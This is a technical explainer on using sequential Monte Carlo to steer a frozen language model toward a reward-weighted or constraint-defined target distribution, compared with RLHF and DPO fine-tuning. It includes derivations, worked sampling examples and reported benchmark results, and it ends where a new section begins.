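# Steering a frozen language model with sequential Monte Carlo instead of alignment fine-tuning

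## Two ways to make a language model behave as wanted

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns probabilities to text. After its first training, on a very large body of web text, it continues any text it receives in a way that resembles its training data. Developers want narrower behaviour, such as answering questions in a certain tone and without certain content. They usually train the model further to get it, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Alignment fine-tuning is the general term for this further training, whether it uses supervised examples, reinforcement learning or preference optimisation.

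A second way leaves the model's weights alone and changes how it generates text. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of algorithms from statistics and signal processing, extends many candidate texts in parallel, scoring them along the way, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. The blog post *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* gives a small demonstration, using a tiny model trained on children's stories, a separate scorer for sadness, and an opening about a prince coming home. Without SMC, the story continued with a cheerful purchase of jewellery, while with SMC and the same weights, the prince found a sad family sitting by the stove.

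Much of alignment training has the same mathematical goal as filtering a model's output, as a few lines of algebra can show.

### From the next token to a whole text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it:

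p0(x) = p0(x₁) · p0(x₂ | x₁) · p0(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here x is the text, x₁ is its first token and so on, and every factor also depends on the prompt. Suppose that after "The sky is" a model gives "very" a probability of 0.1, then "blue" 0.5, then a full stop 0.4. The continuation "very blue." has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02. The symbol p0 stands for the base model, whose weights stay fixed and whose probabilities are the starting point.

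A reply can be probable under p0 without being useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these training methods, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A model without further training might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because a list of questions is a plausible document. The correct answer also has some probability under p0, and both ways of aligning the model have to raise it.

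### What the fine-tuning methods change

Supervised fine-tuning continues the original next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts with good replies, written by people or generated by a stronger model. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach the field followed, used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million.

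Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two replies to the same prompt and picking the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, usually an adapted copy of the language model, to give each reply x a score r(x) that fits these choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer reply x₁ to reply x₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(x₂) − r(x₁))). A reply that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Finally, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, it can replace the reward model.

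*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO adjusts the weights so that the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the starting model. The formula below shows why this amounts to the same thing as RLHF.

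### The distribution that reward training aims at

Maximising the reward alone would go wrong even with a perfect reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model gets the best possible score by producing the single highest-scoring text every time. If several texts tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that, for mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, nothing in the objective stops a model from putting all its probability on one correct solution. Researchers have seen a milder form of this collapse in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where the output became repetitive and less fluent.

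Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p over texts it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ),

with the sum running over all texts x. In words, it is the average, over texts drawn from q, of how much more probable q makes them than p does, on a logarithmic scale. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. It also depends on the order: KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) generally differ, which will matter shortly.

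With the penalty, training seeks the distribution q that maximises

J(q) = (average of r(x) under q) − (1/β) · KL(q‖p0).

The number β says how much the reward counts against staying close to p0. (Much of the literature, Korbak and colleagues included, writes β for the weight of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of β here.) To find the best q, define a distribution σ and the constant Z that makes it sum to one:

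σ(x) = p0(x) · exp(βr(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) · exp(βr(x)).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = (1/β) · [ log σ(x) − log p0(x) + log Z ].

Put this into J(q). The terms with log p0 cancel, and what remains is

J(q) = (1/β) · [ log Z − KL(q‖σ) ].

Since Z does not depend on q and the KL divergence is never negative, J(q) is largest exactly when q equals σ. The identity is now a standard tool; *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) both build on it.

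A toy case shows what σ looks like. Imagine a prompt with only three possible replies.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 35.3% | 1.6% |
| B | 1 | 20% | 27.4% | 8.9% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 37.3% | 89.5% |

For β = 1, Z is 0.7 + 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.1 × 7.39, or about 1.98, and the best attainable value of J is log 1.98, about 0.68. A model that always gave reply C would receive the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, so its J would be about −0.30. The target concentrates on the best reply as β grows and returns to the base model as β falls to zero.

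Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and σ as the posterior. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then Z, the normalising constant, is the probability that a random text from the base model is inoffensive. The same reading applies to strict rules. For a system that must never curse, one multiplies p0 by 0 for every text with a curse word and by 1 for all others, so the clean texts keep their relative probabilities. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases with a potential φ(x), a non-negative score for a text. The target distribution is then p0(x)·φ(x)/Z, and the reward case is φ(x) = exp(βr(x)).

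DPO also follows from this formula. Solving it for the reward gives r(x) as the log-ratio of the target model to the starting model, divided by β, plus a term in Z. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel and DPO can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. This avoids computing Z in full, which is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens, and every prompt has its own Z.

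### One approximation in the weights, or a fresh one for each prompt

The target distribution σ is easy to write down but hard to sample from. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty searches the distributions that the network can represent for one close to σ and stores it in the weights, an approach statisticians call variational inference. The extra computation happens before deployment, and generating a reply afterwards takes no more computation than with the original model. SMC is a sampling method that builds a new approximation of σ for each prompt and discards it when the reply is finished. Using more candidates improves the approximation but requires more computation, which must be repeated for every prompt.

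Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, argue that sampling has an advantage here because one set of weights must serve all prompts, so training gives up accuracy on individual prompts for a good average. (Their own sampler, unlike SMC, repeatedly rewrites the end of a single text.) The argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish how many samples a fresh approximation needs to beat the one stored in the trained weights. That number could be very large on a prompt where the base model rarely produces anything good. The guarantee for SMC holds in the limit of infinitely many candidates, whereas Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) used 15 in most of their experiments in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, which treats a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and their SMC method as two routes to the same σ. They also trained a small separate model to predict future reward, so a system with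 a frozen language model can still require training.

The two methods tend to make different errors in approximating the target distribution σ. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(q‖σ), an average over the model's own output, so the penalty is small when the model stops producing one kind of good reply. The trained model can settle on one style of good answer and lose the others. SMC with too few candidates may never find a good reply. Neither method can correct a bad target. Korbak and colleagues separate the error of choosing the wrong σ from the error of approximating it badly, and a reward model with a blind spot causes the first kind of error whichever method is used.

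The choice of p0 also matters. In RLHF, the penalty is usually measured against the model after supervised fine-tuning, as Rafailov and colleagues note. A fair comparison must therefore freeze that model, whose weights have already had one round of alignment. Freezing the raw web-text model instead makes the task harder for SMC.

### Where the common target ends

Supervised training on demonstrations does not fit the scheme. It minimises the KL divergence in the other order, from the distribution of the demonstrations to the model, and uses no reward. In principle, one can write almost any distribution as p0 times a potential by dividing it by p0, but the developer has only examples and no formula for the potential. A sampler therefore cannot be used until somebody builds a way to score new texts.

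Training on written principles defines a target for SMC in some cases but not others. If a second model judges replies against the principles, and its judgements feed a reward model and KL-penalised training, SMC could aim at the same target. If the principles are used to write or revise example replies, which the model then imitates, the method is supervised training and has no such target. Removing the KL penalty also removes the target, as the collapse onto a single solution showed.

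Commercial training is more complicated. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds of training, and newer ones in which developers train several specialist models and distil them into one. Each round may have its own reward and starting point, so the finished model need not approximate any single p0(x)·φ(x)/Z. Lambert also doubts that heavy post-training only brings out what the base model already contains, and thinks that view holds mainly for lighter recipes. If so, reweighting a frozen model from before such training could fall well short of the trained one, at least with any practical number of candidates. The equivalence is exact for one widely used objective, but only a rough guide for the rest.

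Within those limits, one can compare how reliably the two approaches produce the wanted behaviour, how much computation each needs and when, how far anyone can verify that the output meets the requirement or follows the target, and how they score in experiments. A further question is drift, an unwanted change in behaviour that comes with trying to produce a wanted one.

Lambert describes a 2025 study in which Chu and colleagues trained a model to follow routes through city streets using compass directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. On the left-and-right version, the model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time before training and 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning. When the model was instead trained on the same compass task with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.8%, so the damage came from the kind of training rather than from changing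 weights in general. A frozen model cannot lose an ability in this way, though a sampler with a badly chosen potential can still steer its replies in unintended ways.

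## Stating the desired behaviour as a program

To steer a frozen model, a developer first has to express the desired behaviour as a potential φ(x), a score that an ordinary computer program can calculate. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) lists signals that such a program could use when the text is computer code. The program could run a type checker, try the code on a test case, simulate what a robot would do with it, score several possible completions, or get another language model's critique of the code so far. Each of these checks turns a text into a number, so the sampler can treat them all alike.

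### From a wish to a score

A hard constraint, such as the ban on curse words or a test of whether a text follows a programming language's grammar, returns 0 or 1. The documentation for GenLM Control, a Python library for this kind of steering, includes a small example. A JSON schema, a formal description of the fields in a data record, requires a book's title, a page count between 1 and 2,000, and one of three genres. The library turns the schema into a potential. In the sample output, a model with one billion parameters produces a record for *The Lord of the Rings* with 1,200 pages and one for *The Great Gatsby* with 178. The schema would also have accepted *The Great Gatsby* as a 2,000-page mystery, because it constrains the form of the record and doesn't check whether the details are correct.

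A graded score can take any non-negative value. With a reward model it is exp(βr(x)), as in RLHF. With a classifier it can be the estimated probability that the text is harmless, and with a second language model it can be the probability of answering "yes" to a question about the text. Such scores discourage a behaviour without forbidding it. Suppose the base model gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and a classifier scores every harmful reply 0.05 and every harmless one 0.95. The share of harmful replies in the target distribution is then 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 1.3%. Rounding the scores to 0 and 1 would reduce that share to zero in this example, but real classifiers make mistakes, and rounding would also rule out every harmless reply that the classifier misjudged.

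A program can combine several constraints or preferences by multiplying their potentials. A single zero excludes a text whatever its other scores. For graded scores, multiplying potentials is equivalent to adding rewards. Each added hard constraint also shrinks the share of the base model's texts that qualify. If ten independent constraints each hold for half of all texts, all ten hold for one text in 1,024.

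McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the effect of adding a second constraint. Their models wrote an English tutor's side of a conversation, and each turn had to contain a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in -ing. Qwen 2 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, did this 95% of the time with four candidate texts. Success fell to 85% when a second potential restricted the model to about 3,400 words that learners at the student's level know. Doubling the number of candidates raised it to 94%.

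### Programs that define a distribution

In 2023, Lew and colleagues proposed a more general way to define a target than one score for a finished text. Their Feynman-Kac Transformer model has a starting state, a rule for extending that state with the help of a language model, and a potential that returns a factor at every step. (The Feynman-Kac formula, from mathematics, weights random paths by factors collected along the way. A transformer is the usual kind of network in a language model.) The probability of a finished text s is proportional to

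the average of [1 if the run ends in s, otherwise 0] · w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T,

where the average runs over random runs of the extension rule and w₁ to w_T are the factors from its T steps.

The target p0(x)·φ(x)/Z is the special case in which each step draws one token from the base model and its factor is the score of the text with the new token divided by the score without it. The empty text has a score of 1, so when the factors are multiplied, the intermediate scores cancel and only φ(x) remains. The general form also allows the state to hold more than text. For example, a program that writes a shopping list can track the remaining budget.

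LLaMPPL, a library by Lew and colleagues, lets a user write such a model as a short Python program. This is a form of probabilistic programming, and *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) points out that probabilistic programming separates modelling from inference. The user writes what one step does to one candidate text, or particle, and the library runs many particles side by side, copying some and dropping others.

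The tutorial that Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Steering Language Models*, provide for LLaMPPL includes a program that completes a weather forecast without using the letter "e". In plain pseudocode it looks like this:

```
1  text = "The weather today is expected to be"
2  banned = all tokens that contain the letter "e"
   repeat for each particle until it finishes:
3      observe that the next token is not in banned
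4      sample the next token and add it to the text
5      if that token ends the sentence, finish
```

Line 1 sets the prompt, which may contain the letter because the rule applies only to the text that follows. Line 2 builds the list of banned tokens once, before generation starts. Line 3 removes the banned tokens from the coming draw and multiplies the particle's importance weight by the total probability that the base model gave the allowed tokens. The importance weight is a running score that starts at 1 and is unrelated to the weights inside the model. Line 4 draws one of the remaining tokens in proportion to its probability under the base model, and line 5 stops at a full stop, a question mark, an exclamation mark or the model's own end marker.

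Without the multiplication in line 3, the program would sample from the wrong distribution. Suppose half the particles continue with "hot" and half with "in". The allowed tokens have 90% of the probability after "hot" but only 10% after "in", which the model would nearly always follow with "the". Among the base model's own texts that get past this point without an "e", nine in ten therefore use "hot". Banning tokens alone would leave the split at fifty-fifty, while importance weights of 0.9 and 0.1 restore the nine-to-one ratio.

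LLaMPPL also has an instruction called condition, which runs a yes-or-no test and sets the importance weight to zero if the test fails. It suits checks that make sense only after a whole word or line.

Grand and colleagues show five completions by Meta's Llama 2, none of which contains an "e". One reads simply "sunny and cool." Two others give the temperature as 34° (81°F), although 34°C is 93°F. The program excluded the letter but didn't check facts, so accuracy depended on the base model.

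### Cheap checks and expensive checks

Line 3 of the program has to check every token in the vocabulary before it can draw one. That is easy when the constraint is a banned letter. For grammars and text patterns, efficient algorithms can check tens of thousands of possible next tokens in parallel. Running a program on a test case is much slower. If one run took 30 milliseconds, drawing a single token for a single particle would take 25 minutes, because 50,000 possible next tokens would have to be tried one after another.

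Loula and colleagues therefore divide potentials into two groups by how much computation they need. They apply the faster ones to every candidate token, so that the sampler draws only from tokens that pass. They apply the slower ones only to the text that each particle has actually sampled, and adjust that particle's importance weight accordingly. The division differed across their four tasks.

| Task | Cheap check, on every candidate token | Expensive check, on the sampled text |
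|---|---|---|
| Stating an agent's goal in a planning language | Syntax of the planning language | Simulate a known plan and compare the result with the goal |
| Python for data science | None | Run the code so far on a test case and look for errors |
| Database queries in SQL | SQL grammar | Check that each column belongs to a table in the query |
| Designing molecules | Syntax of the notation for molecules | Check the partial molecule for validity |

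The Python task has no fast check because the base model, Llama 3 70B, already wrote grammatical Python reliably, and its remaining errors appeared only when the code ran. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because many of them only need to run at the end of a statement or clause.

GenLM Control supports this division and lets each potential score finished and unfinished texts differently. For the "enjoy" construction, McCurdy and colleagues use a simple search for the word "enjoy" while the model is generating the text. Once the text is complete, a grammatical parser confirms that a verb ending in -ing depends on "enjoy". The search alone is not enough, because "something" in "enjoy something" also ends in -ing but is not a verb.

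With both kinds of potential, if a partial text scores zero, every continuation of it must also score zero. The sampler discards any particle whose importance weight is zero, so that particle could not be extended into a text with a positive score. A spending limit satisfies this rule because a list that has gone over budget stays over budget as it grows. If the text must include a certain word, a partial text without it must not score zero, because the word may still come. The partial score can only favour texts that already contain the word.

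Careless checks break the rule in ways that are hard to notice. One benchmark task forbids the words "be", "this" and "is". A check after every token might reject "be" before it could become "because", which would rule out acceptable sentences containing "because". The sample program from Grand and colleagues avoids this by generating a whole word before checking it. Python code has a similar problem, because a half-written line fails to run even if the finished line would work. Loula and colleagues therefore run the code only up to its last complete statement.

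### Letting a model write the program

Writing a separate program by hand for every request would limit the method to people who can code and have the time. In DisCIPL, a system by Grand and colleagues, a large planner model turns the request into a LLaMPPL program, and a small follower model generates the text under the program's control. If the program crashes, the planner receives the error message and can try again. The planner was GPT-4o and the follower was Llama-3.2-1B, both from 2024. The planner's instructions included the tutorial and hand-written programs for other types of task, but none for the type being tested.

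One request is for a sentence of exactly 18 words with "Glasgow" as the fourth, "in" as the eighth and "and" as the eleventh. The program lets the follower write three words freely, then forces "Glasgow" and multiplies the importance weight by the probability of that word there. A particle that begins "The students at Glasgow" keeps a relatively high weight, while one that begins "The big brown Glasgow" gets a low weight and is soon dropped. Every surviving text has the required words in the required positions, and the sampler searches among these texts for one that reads naturally.

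The tests used sentence and paragraph tasks from COLLIE, a benchmark for writing under constraints, and four longer puzzles: a poem with eight lines of eight words, a grant abstract with forbidden words, an ingredients list with a budget, and a travel itinerary. The table gives the chance that a text drawn from each system's output met all the requirements.

| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
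|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| DisCIPL with SMC | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| The same, with an expert's program as a model | 94% | 89% | 70% |
| o1, a reasoning model from 2024 | 95% | 99% | 82% |

On the sentence tasks, adding the program helped far more than using a larger model. The small follower's score rose from 4% to 81% with the program, while the planner scored 24% when it wrote the sentences itself. MIT EECS's *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* reports a cost about 80% lower than o1's. However, DisCIPL's sentences were rated less coherent, averaging 5.7 out of 10 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, compared with 7.7 for o1 and 9.1 for GPT-4o.

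Steering also did worse than simply asking the planner on some tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o alone met the requirements of the grant abstract 98% of the time, while DisCIPL met them in 20% of its ten runs, and 40% of the runs ended in a program error. On sentences that only had to contain certain words, GPT-4o scored 96% and DisCIPL 53%. For these sentences, the planner tended to write programs that compared particles after every word. The importance weights in these programs reflect how natural a text is under a neutral prompt, and the required words are improbable under that prompt. Comparing after every word therefore tends to drop the particles that have just included a required word. An expert would compare particles only after each has produced its next required word. Modelling is therefore not fully separate from inference, because whoever writes the program still needs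 some understanding of the sampler.

Some of the planner's programs ran without crashing but were still wrong. One correctly limited a sentence to 102 characters but then forced a punctuation mark at the end, which made 103. Another converted each generated word to lower case before comparing it with "Oxford", so the comparison never succeeded and the text ran on until it reached its limit. The planner also writes a test for the finished text, and these tests agreed closely with the benchmark's own checkers, so a user would usually learn that a program had failed, but not why.

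McCurdy and colleagues tried the same approach on a much larger scale, with the more recent GPT-5.4 as planner. After a script repaired common coding errors, GPT-5.4 had usable potentials for 1,218 of the 1,222 skills in the English Grammar Profile, a catalogue of what learners can do at each level. With these potentials and 16 particles, Llama 3.1 8B produced the intended construction 89% of the time at the lowest level and 75% at the highest. GPT-5.4 scored 95% and 96% when it wrote the text itself. Someone who can afford the planner for every reply would do better to use it directly. Steering is useful when a small model has to run many times, perhaps on a phone, with programs the planner wrote once.

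### What has no exact checker

All these tasks involve something that a program can count, match, parse or run. For example, a model might have to write valid SQL to answer "For each stadium, how many concerts are there?" from a database with known tables. A parser can determine at every token whether the query could still become grammatical, and a second check can confirm that the columns belong to the tables in the query. Both checks follow from the definition of SQL and the layout of the database, so neither needs training examples or human ratings.

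A valid query can still count the wrong thing. Loula and colleagues found that, with both checks and SMC, Llama 3.1 8B returned the right result for 62% of the questions. They could measure this because the benchmark supplied a correct query for comparison, which a user with a new question would not have.

Honesty is harder to specify as a program than valid SQL, because no grammar separates honest sentences from dishonest ones. A checker would have to determine whether a statement is true and whether the model has information that contradicts it. Harmlessness depends on the reader and the situation, since the same paragraph about drug doses could help a nurse and endanger somebody else. A program can enforce parts of either requirement, for example by blocking anything that looks like a credit card number. For the rest, the developer needs a learned score from a classifier, a reward model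 or a language model acting as judge, and that scorer is often trained on the same human comparisons that RLHF uses. The base model stays frozen, but much of the alignment work moves into training the scorer, and the sampler may exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Many requirements are harder for a program to check than SQL but easier than honesty. For example, one skill in the English Grammar Profile is using "but" to add an unexpected contrast. A program can find the "but", yet people may disagree about whether the contrast is unexpected. Even the check for "enjoy" is less exact than it looks, because it relies on spaCy, a language-processing library whose parser is itself a trained model. The DisCIPL team has so far concentrated on hard constraints. According to MIT EECS, the team plans to test users' fuzzy preferences later, which are difficult to express in code.

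Language-model judges could fill the gap, and *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes large-scale safety evaluation as almost entirely dependent on them. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) objects that a judge is a black box whose verdicts nobody can verify, that running it on every output takes a lot of computation, and that it detects harm only after the model has produced it. The objection about late detection is weaker against SMC, which can use a judge on partial texts and drop a bad one early. But this requires running the judge many times per reply, which makes the objection about computation stronger, and the judge's verdicts remain just as hard to verify.

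One reply is that a program can at least be inspected. Anyone who reads the "Oxford" program can find the faulty comparison and correct it in one line, which is not possible with a fine-tuned model. McCurdy and colleagues made this kind of correction in an experiment with 29 grammar skills. Eight of the skills had consistently low accuracy, so the researchers rewrote the potentials for those eight by hand, without retraining anything. A teacher with some programming knowledge could do the same.

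This advantage holds for explicit code but weakens considerably when the program calls a judge. The developer can still read and change how the program combines its scores, which threshold it uses and which rules are absolute. The developer can also rewrite the policy in the judge's instructions, but the judge may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* examined whether judges adapt when a policy changes, for instance by marking a question about wine as unsafe once the policy forbids alcohol. They generally did not, and kept applying the safety boundary they had learned in training. A developer would probably have to retrain or replace the judge to change that boundary.

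## Running the particle filter

Besides the base model and the potential, SMC needs a proposal q, the distribution from which it draws each new token. The algorithm, also called a particle filter, starts with N empty texts, or particles, each with an importance weight of 1. It repeats the first four steps below until every particle has finished, then takes the fifth.

1. Extend each unfinished particle by one token from the proposal.
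2. Multiply the particle's importance weight by a factor for the new token.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights to get the particle's share, Wᵢ. Then compute the effective sample size, 1/ΣWᵢ².
4. If the effective sample size is below a chosen threshold, resample: draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and with probabilities Wᵢ, and give every copy the average of the old weights.
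5. Return one finished particle, picked at random with probabilities Wᵢ.

The update in step 2 is

w_t = w_(t−1) · [ p0(x_t | x_<t) / q(x_t | x_<t) ] · [ φ(x_≤t) / φ(x_<t) ],

where x_<t is the text before the new token and x_≤t is the text with it. The first ratio corrects for drawing from q instead of the base model, and it equals 1 if the two are the same. If q is the base model with the forbidden tokens removed, the ratio equals the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is the factor from line 3 of the weather program. The second ratio is the change in the text's score. Because the partial scores cancel by the end of the text, the choice of them affects how unequal the weights become along the way but leaves the target unchanged, as McCurdy and colleagues point out.

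The effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, measures that inequality. Ten particles of equal weight have shares of 0.1 each, so their effective sample size is 1/(10 × 0.01) = 10. If one particle holds all the weight, the effective sample size is 1, and the computation used for the other nine is wasted. Resampling fills the ten places with copies of the particles, chosen in proportion to their weight. A particle with a share of 0.3 gets three places on average, and its copies then continue in different ways.

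The simplest version, the bootstrap filter, uses the base model as the proposal and resamples after every token. It produced the story about the sad family in *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. More recent work usually adds the test in step 4. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) does this and applies the loop to several language models at once.

Step 5 picks at random because the goal is to sample from the target distribution. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) states that as N grows, the probability of returning a given text approaches its probability under the target. It adds that someone who only wants a correct answer could probably do better by taking the most probable text in the final set, or one that agrees with most of the others.

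### A text with two tokens

A small example, adapted from Lipkin and colleagues, shows what the weights do. The constraint is that the text ends well. The first token is `a` with probability 0.9 or `b` with probability 0.1. The second token satisfies the constraint with probability 0.01 after `a` and 0.8 after `b`.

The base model satisfies the constraint with probability Z = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089. Texts that start with *b* contribute 0.08 of this, so they make up 0.08/0.089, or about 90%, of the target distribution. They make up only 10% of the base model's distribution. The share rises because 99% of texts that start with *a* violate the constraint.

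Rejection sampling draws complete texts from the base model until one ends well. It follows the target exactly and needs 1/0.089, or about 11, tries on average. The number has no upper limit, and one run in twenty takes more than 32 tries. Best-of-N fixes the number in advance. With ten texts, at least one ends well 61% of the time, and choosing at random among those that do again gives b 90% of the time. In the other 39% of runs it has nothing acceptable to return. (With a graded score, best-of-N would keep the highest-scoring text and so would no longer sample from the target.)

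Token masking, the most common way to enforce a format, removes forbidden tokens before each draw. Both *a* and *b* are allowed as the first token because each can still lead to a good ending, so the model still draws *a* 90% of the time. At the second token, masking removes the bad endings, so every text ends well, but only 10% start with *b*.

SMC can use masking as its proposal and correct the result with weights. Masking removes no probability at the first token, so every weight stays at 1. At the second token, a particle that started with a gets a weight of 0.01, and one that started with b gets 0.8. If nine of ten particles start with a and one with b, the weights add up to 9 × 0.01 + 0.8 = 0.89. The b particle has 0.8/0.89, or about 90%, of the total weight, which matches the target. The effective sample size is then about 1.2.

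However, all ten particles miss b with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and weighting cannot restore a text that was never sampled. Averaged over all runs, SMC with ten particles returns b 60% of the time. In the runs that miss b, all ten weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 10, its best possible value. The effective sample size measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the sampled particles, not whether better ones are missing.

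| Method | Texts generated | Ends well | Share of b among texts that end well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 11 on average | 100% | 90% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 61% | 90% |
| Token masking | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| SMC, 10 particles | 10 | 100% | 60% |
| SMC, 50 particles | 50 | 100% | 87% |

Rejection sampling is the best choice on this example because it is exact and generating 11 short texts takes little compute. But the compute it needs grows quickly with the length of the text. If the text consists of ten such pairs in a row and all ten must end well, Z is 0.089¹⁰ and rejection sampling needs about 32 billion tries. Masking still succeeds on the first try, but on average only one of its ten pairs has b, compared with nine under the target.

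Resampling also starts to matter with the longer text. Importance sampling runs ten particles to the end before weighting them, and the text it returns has b in two or three pairs. SMC resamples after each pair, so most of the particles that start the next pair are copies of those that chose b. The text it returns has b in about six pairs. Getting closer to nine requires more particles or a twist function, which would estimate after the first token how likely each text is to end well.

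Masking disallowed tokens can lead a model to text it cannot plausibly continue. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. With masking, one continuation ran "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The fragment "mortg" is allowed because it has five letters, but the model has no plausible way to continue, since "mortgage" is too long. In SMC, the allowed tokens' low probability makes the particle's weight collapse, and the particle is replaced with a copy of one that avoided the word.

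Beam search also keeps several candidates, but it looks for the single most probable text, which tends to be very short. In the same experiment, a wide beam search completed the sentence with "no" and stopped. The model gives that completion a probability of about 1 in 125,000, which is still higher than that of any particular long sentence, because long sentences divide their probability among an enormous number of variants. Adding computation worsens this bias in beam search but brings SMC closer to the target.

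How much the distortion lowers accuracy depends on the task. Loula and colleagues tested masking with and without importance weights. The weights raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.7% on database queries but made no significant difference on stating an agent's goal. They suspect that masking distorts code less than it distorts ordinary prose.

### Drawing an allowed token without checking them all

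Masking is impractical when checks are slow, because it must check the whole vocabulary at every step. Lipkin and colleagues introduced adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which draws from exactly the same distribution with far fewer checks.

The sampler uses the fact that a language model usually puts most of its probability on a few tokens. It draws a token from the base model and checks only that one. If the token fails, the sampler removes it and draws again from the rest until one passes. The token that passes is added to the particle.

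The particle also needs an importance weight, and the correct factor is the total probability L of the allowed tokens, which the sampler has avoided computing. It therefore estimates L. It continues drawing, with the failed tokens still removed, until a token passes for a second time, and then computes

estimate of L = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1),

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens that failed in the first round and n is the number that failed in both rounds together.

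Suppose a text under the five-letter rule ends in "north", and the model gives "ern" a probability of 0.5, "east" 0.2 and a space 0.3. Only the space is allowed, so L is 0.3. In one possible run, "ern" fails and then the space passes in the first round, and "east" fails and then the space passes in the second. Then ψ is 0.5 and n is 2, so the estimate is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Other runs give estimates between 0.1 and 1, and the average over all runs, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 0.3. SMC remains valid with random weights as long as they are right on average, although noisier weights require more particles.

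In the experiments, the method typically checked two or three tokens per step, which takes less than a tenth of a second at 30 milliseconds per token. The number of checks rises when the model gives forbidden tokens high probability, because the sampler has to check every forbidden token that is more probable than all the allowed ones combined. Sampling is therefore also faster with a better base model, which tends to satisfy the constraint anyway.

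Lipkin and colleagues could feasibly run full masking on only one of their five tasks, writing strings that match a complicated pattern. Masking took 6.9 seconds per string. Drawing and checking took 0.13 seconds, about 50 times less, with no loss of accuracy. They then compared five ways of using the same checks, and the table gives the accuracy of each on four of the tasks.

| Task | Base model | One text from the masked distribution | Ten complete texts, failures discarded | SMC, 10 particles, check after each draw | SMC, 5 particles, adaptive rejection |
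|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating an agent's goal | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 47.9% | 52.8% |
| JSON records | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 86.6% | 90.3% |
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| Pattern matching | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 99.0% |

The gain from SMC is large on the first task and hardly visible on database queries, where the last three columns lie within each other's margins of error. On pattern matching, a single text from the masked distribution is enough. The check there is exact, meaning it accepts a partial string only if some valid continuation exists, so masking never runs into a dead end. Masking can still distort the distribution, as the a/b example shows, but testing whether strings match a pattern would not detect that. Halving the number of particles didn't always save time. On JSON records, five particles took 10.5 seconds and ten took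 6.3.

### Particles, blocks, thresholds and resampling schemes

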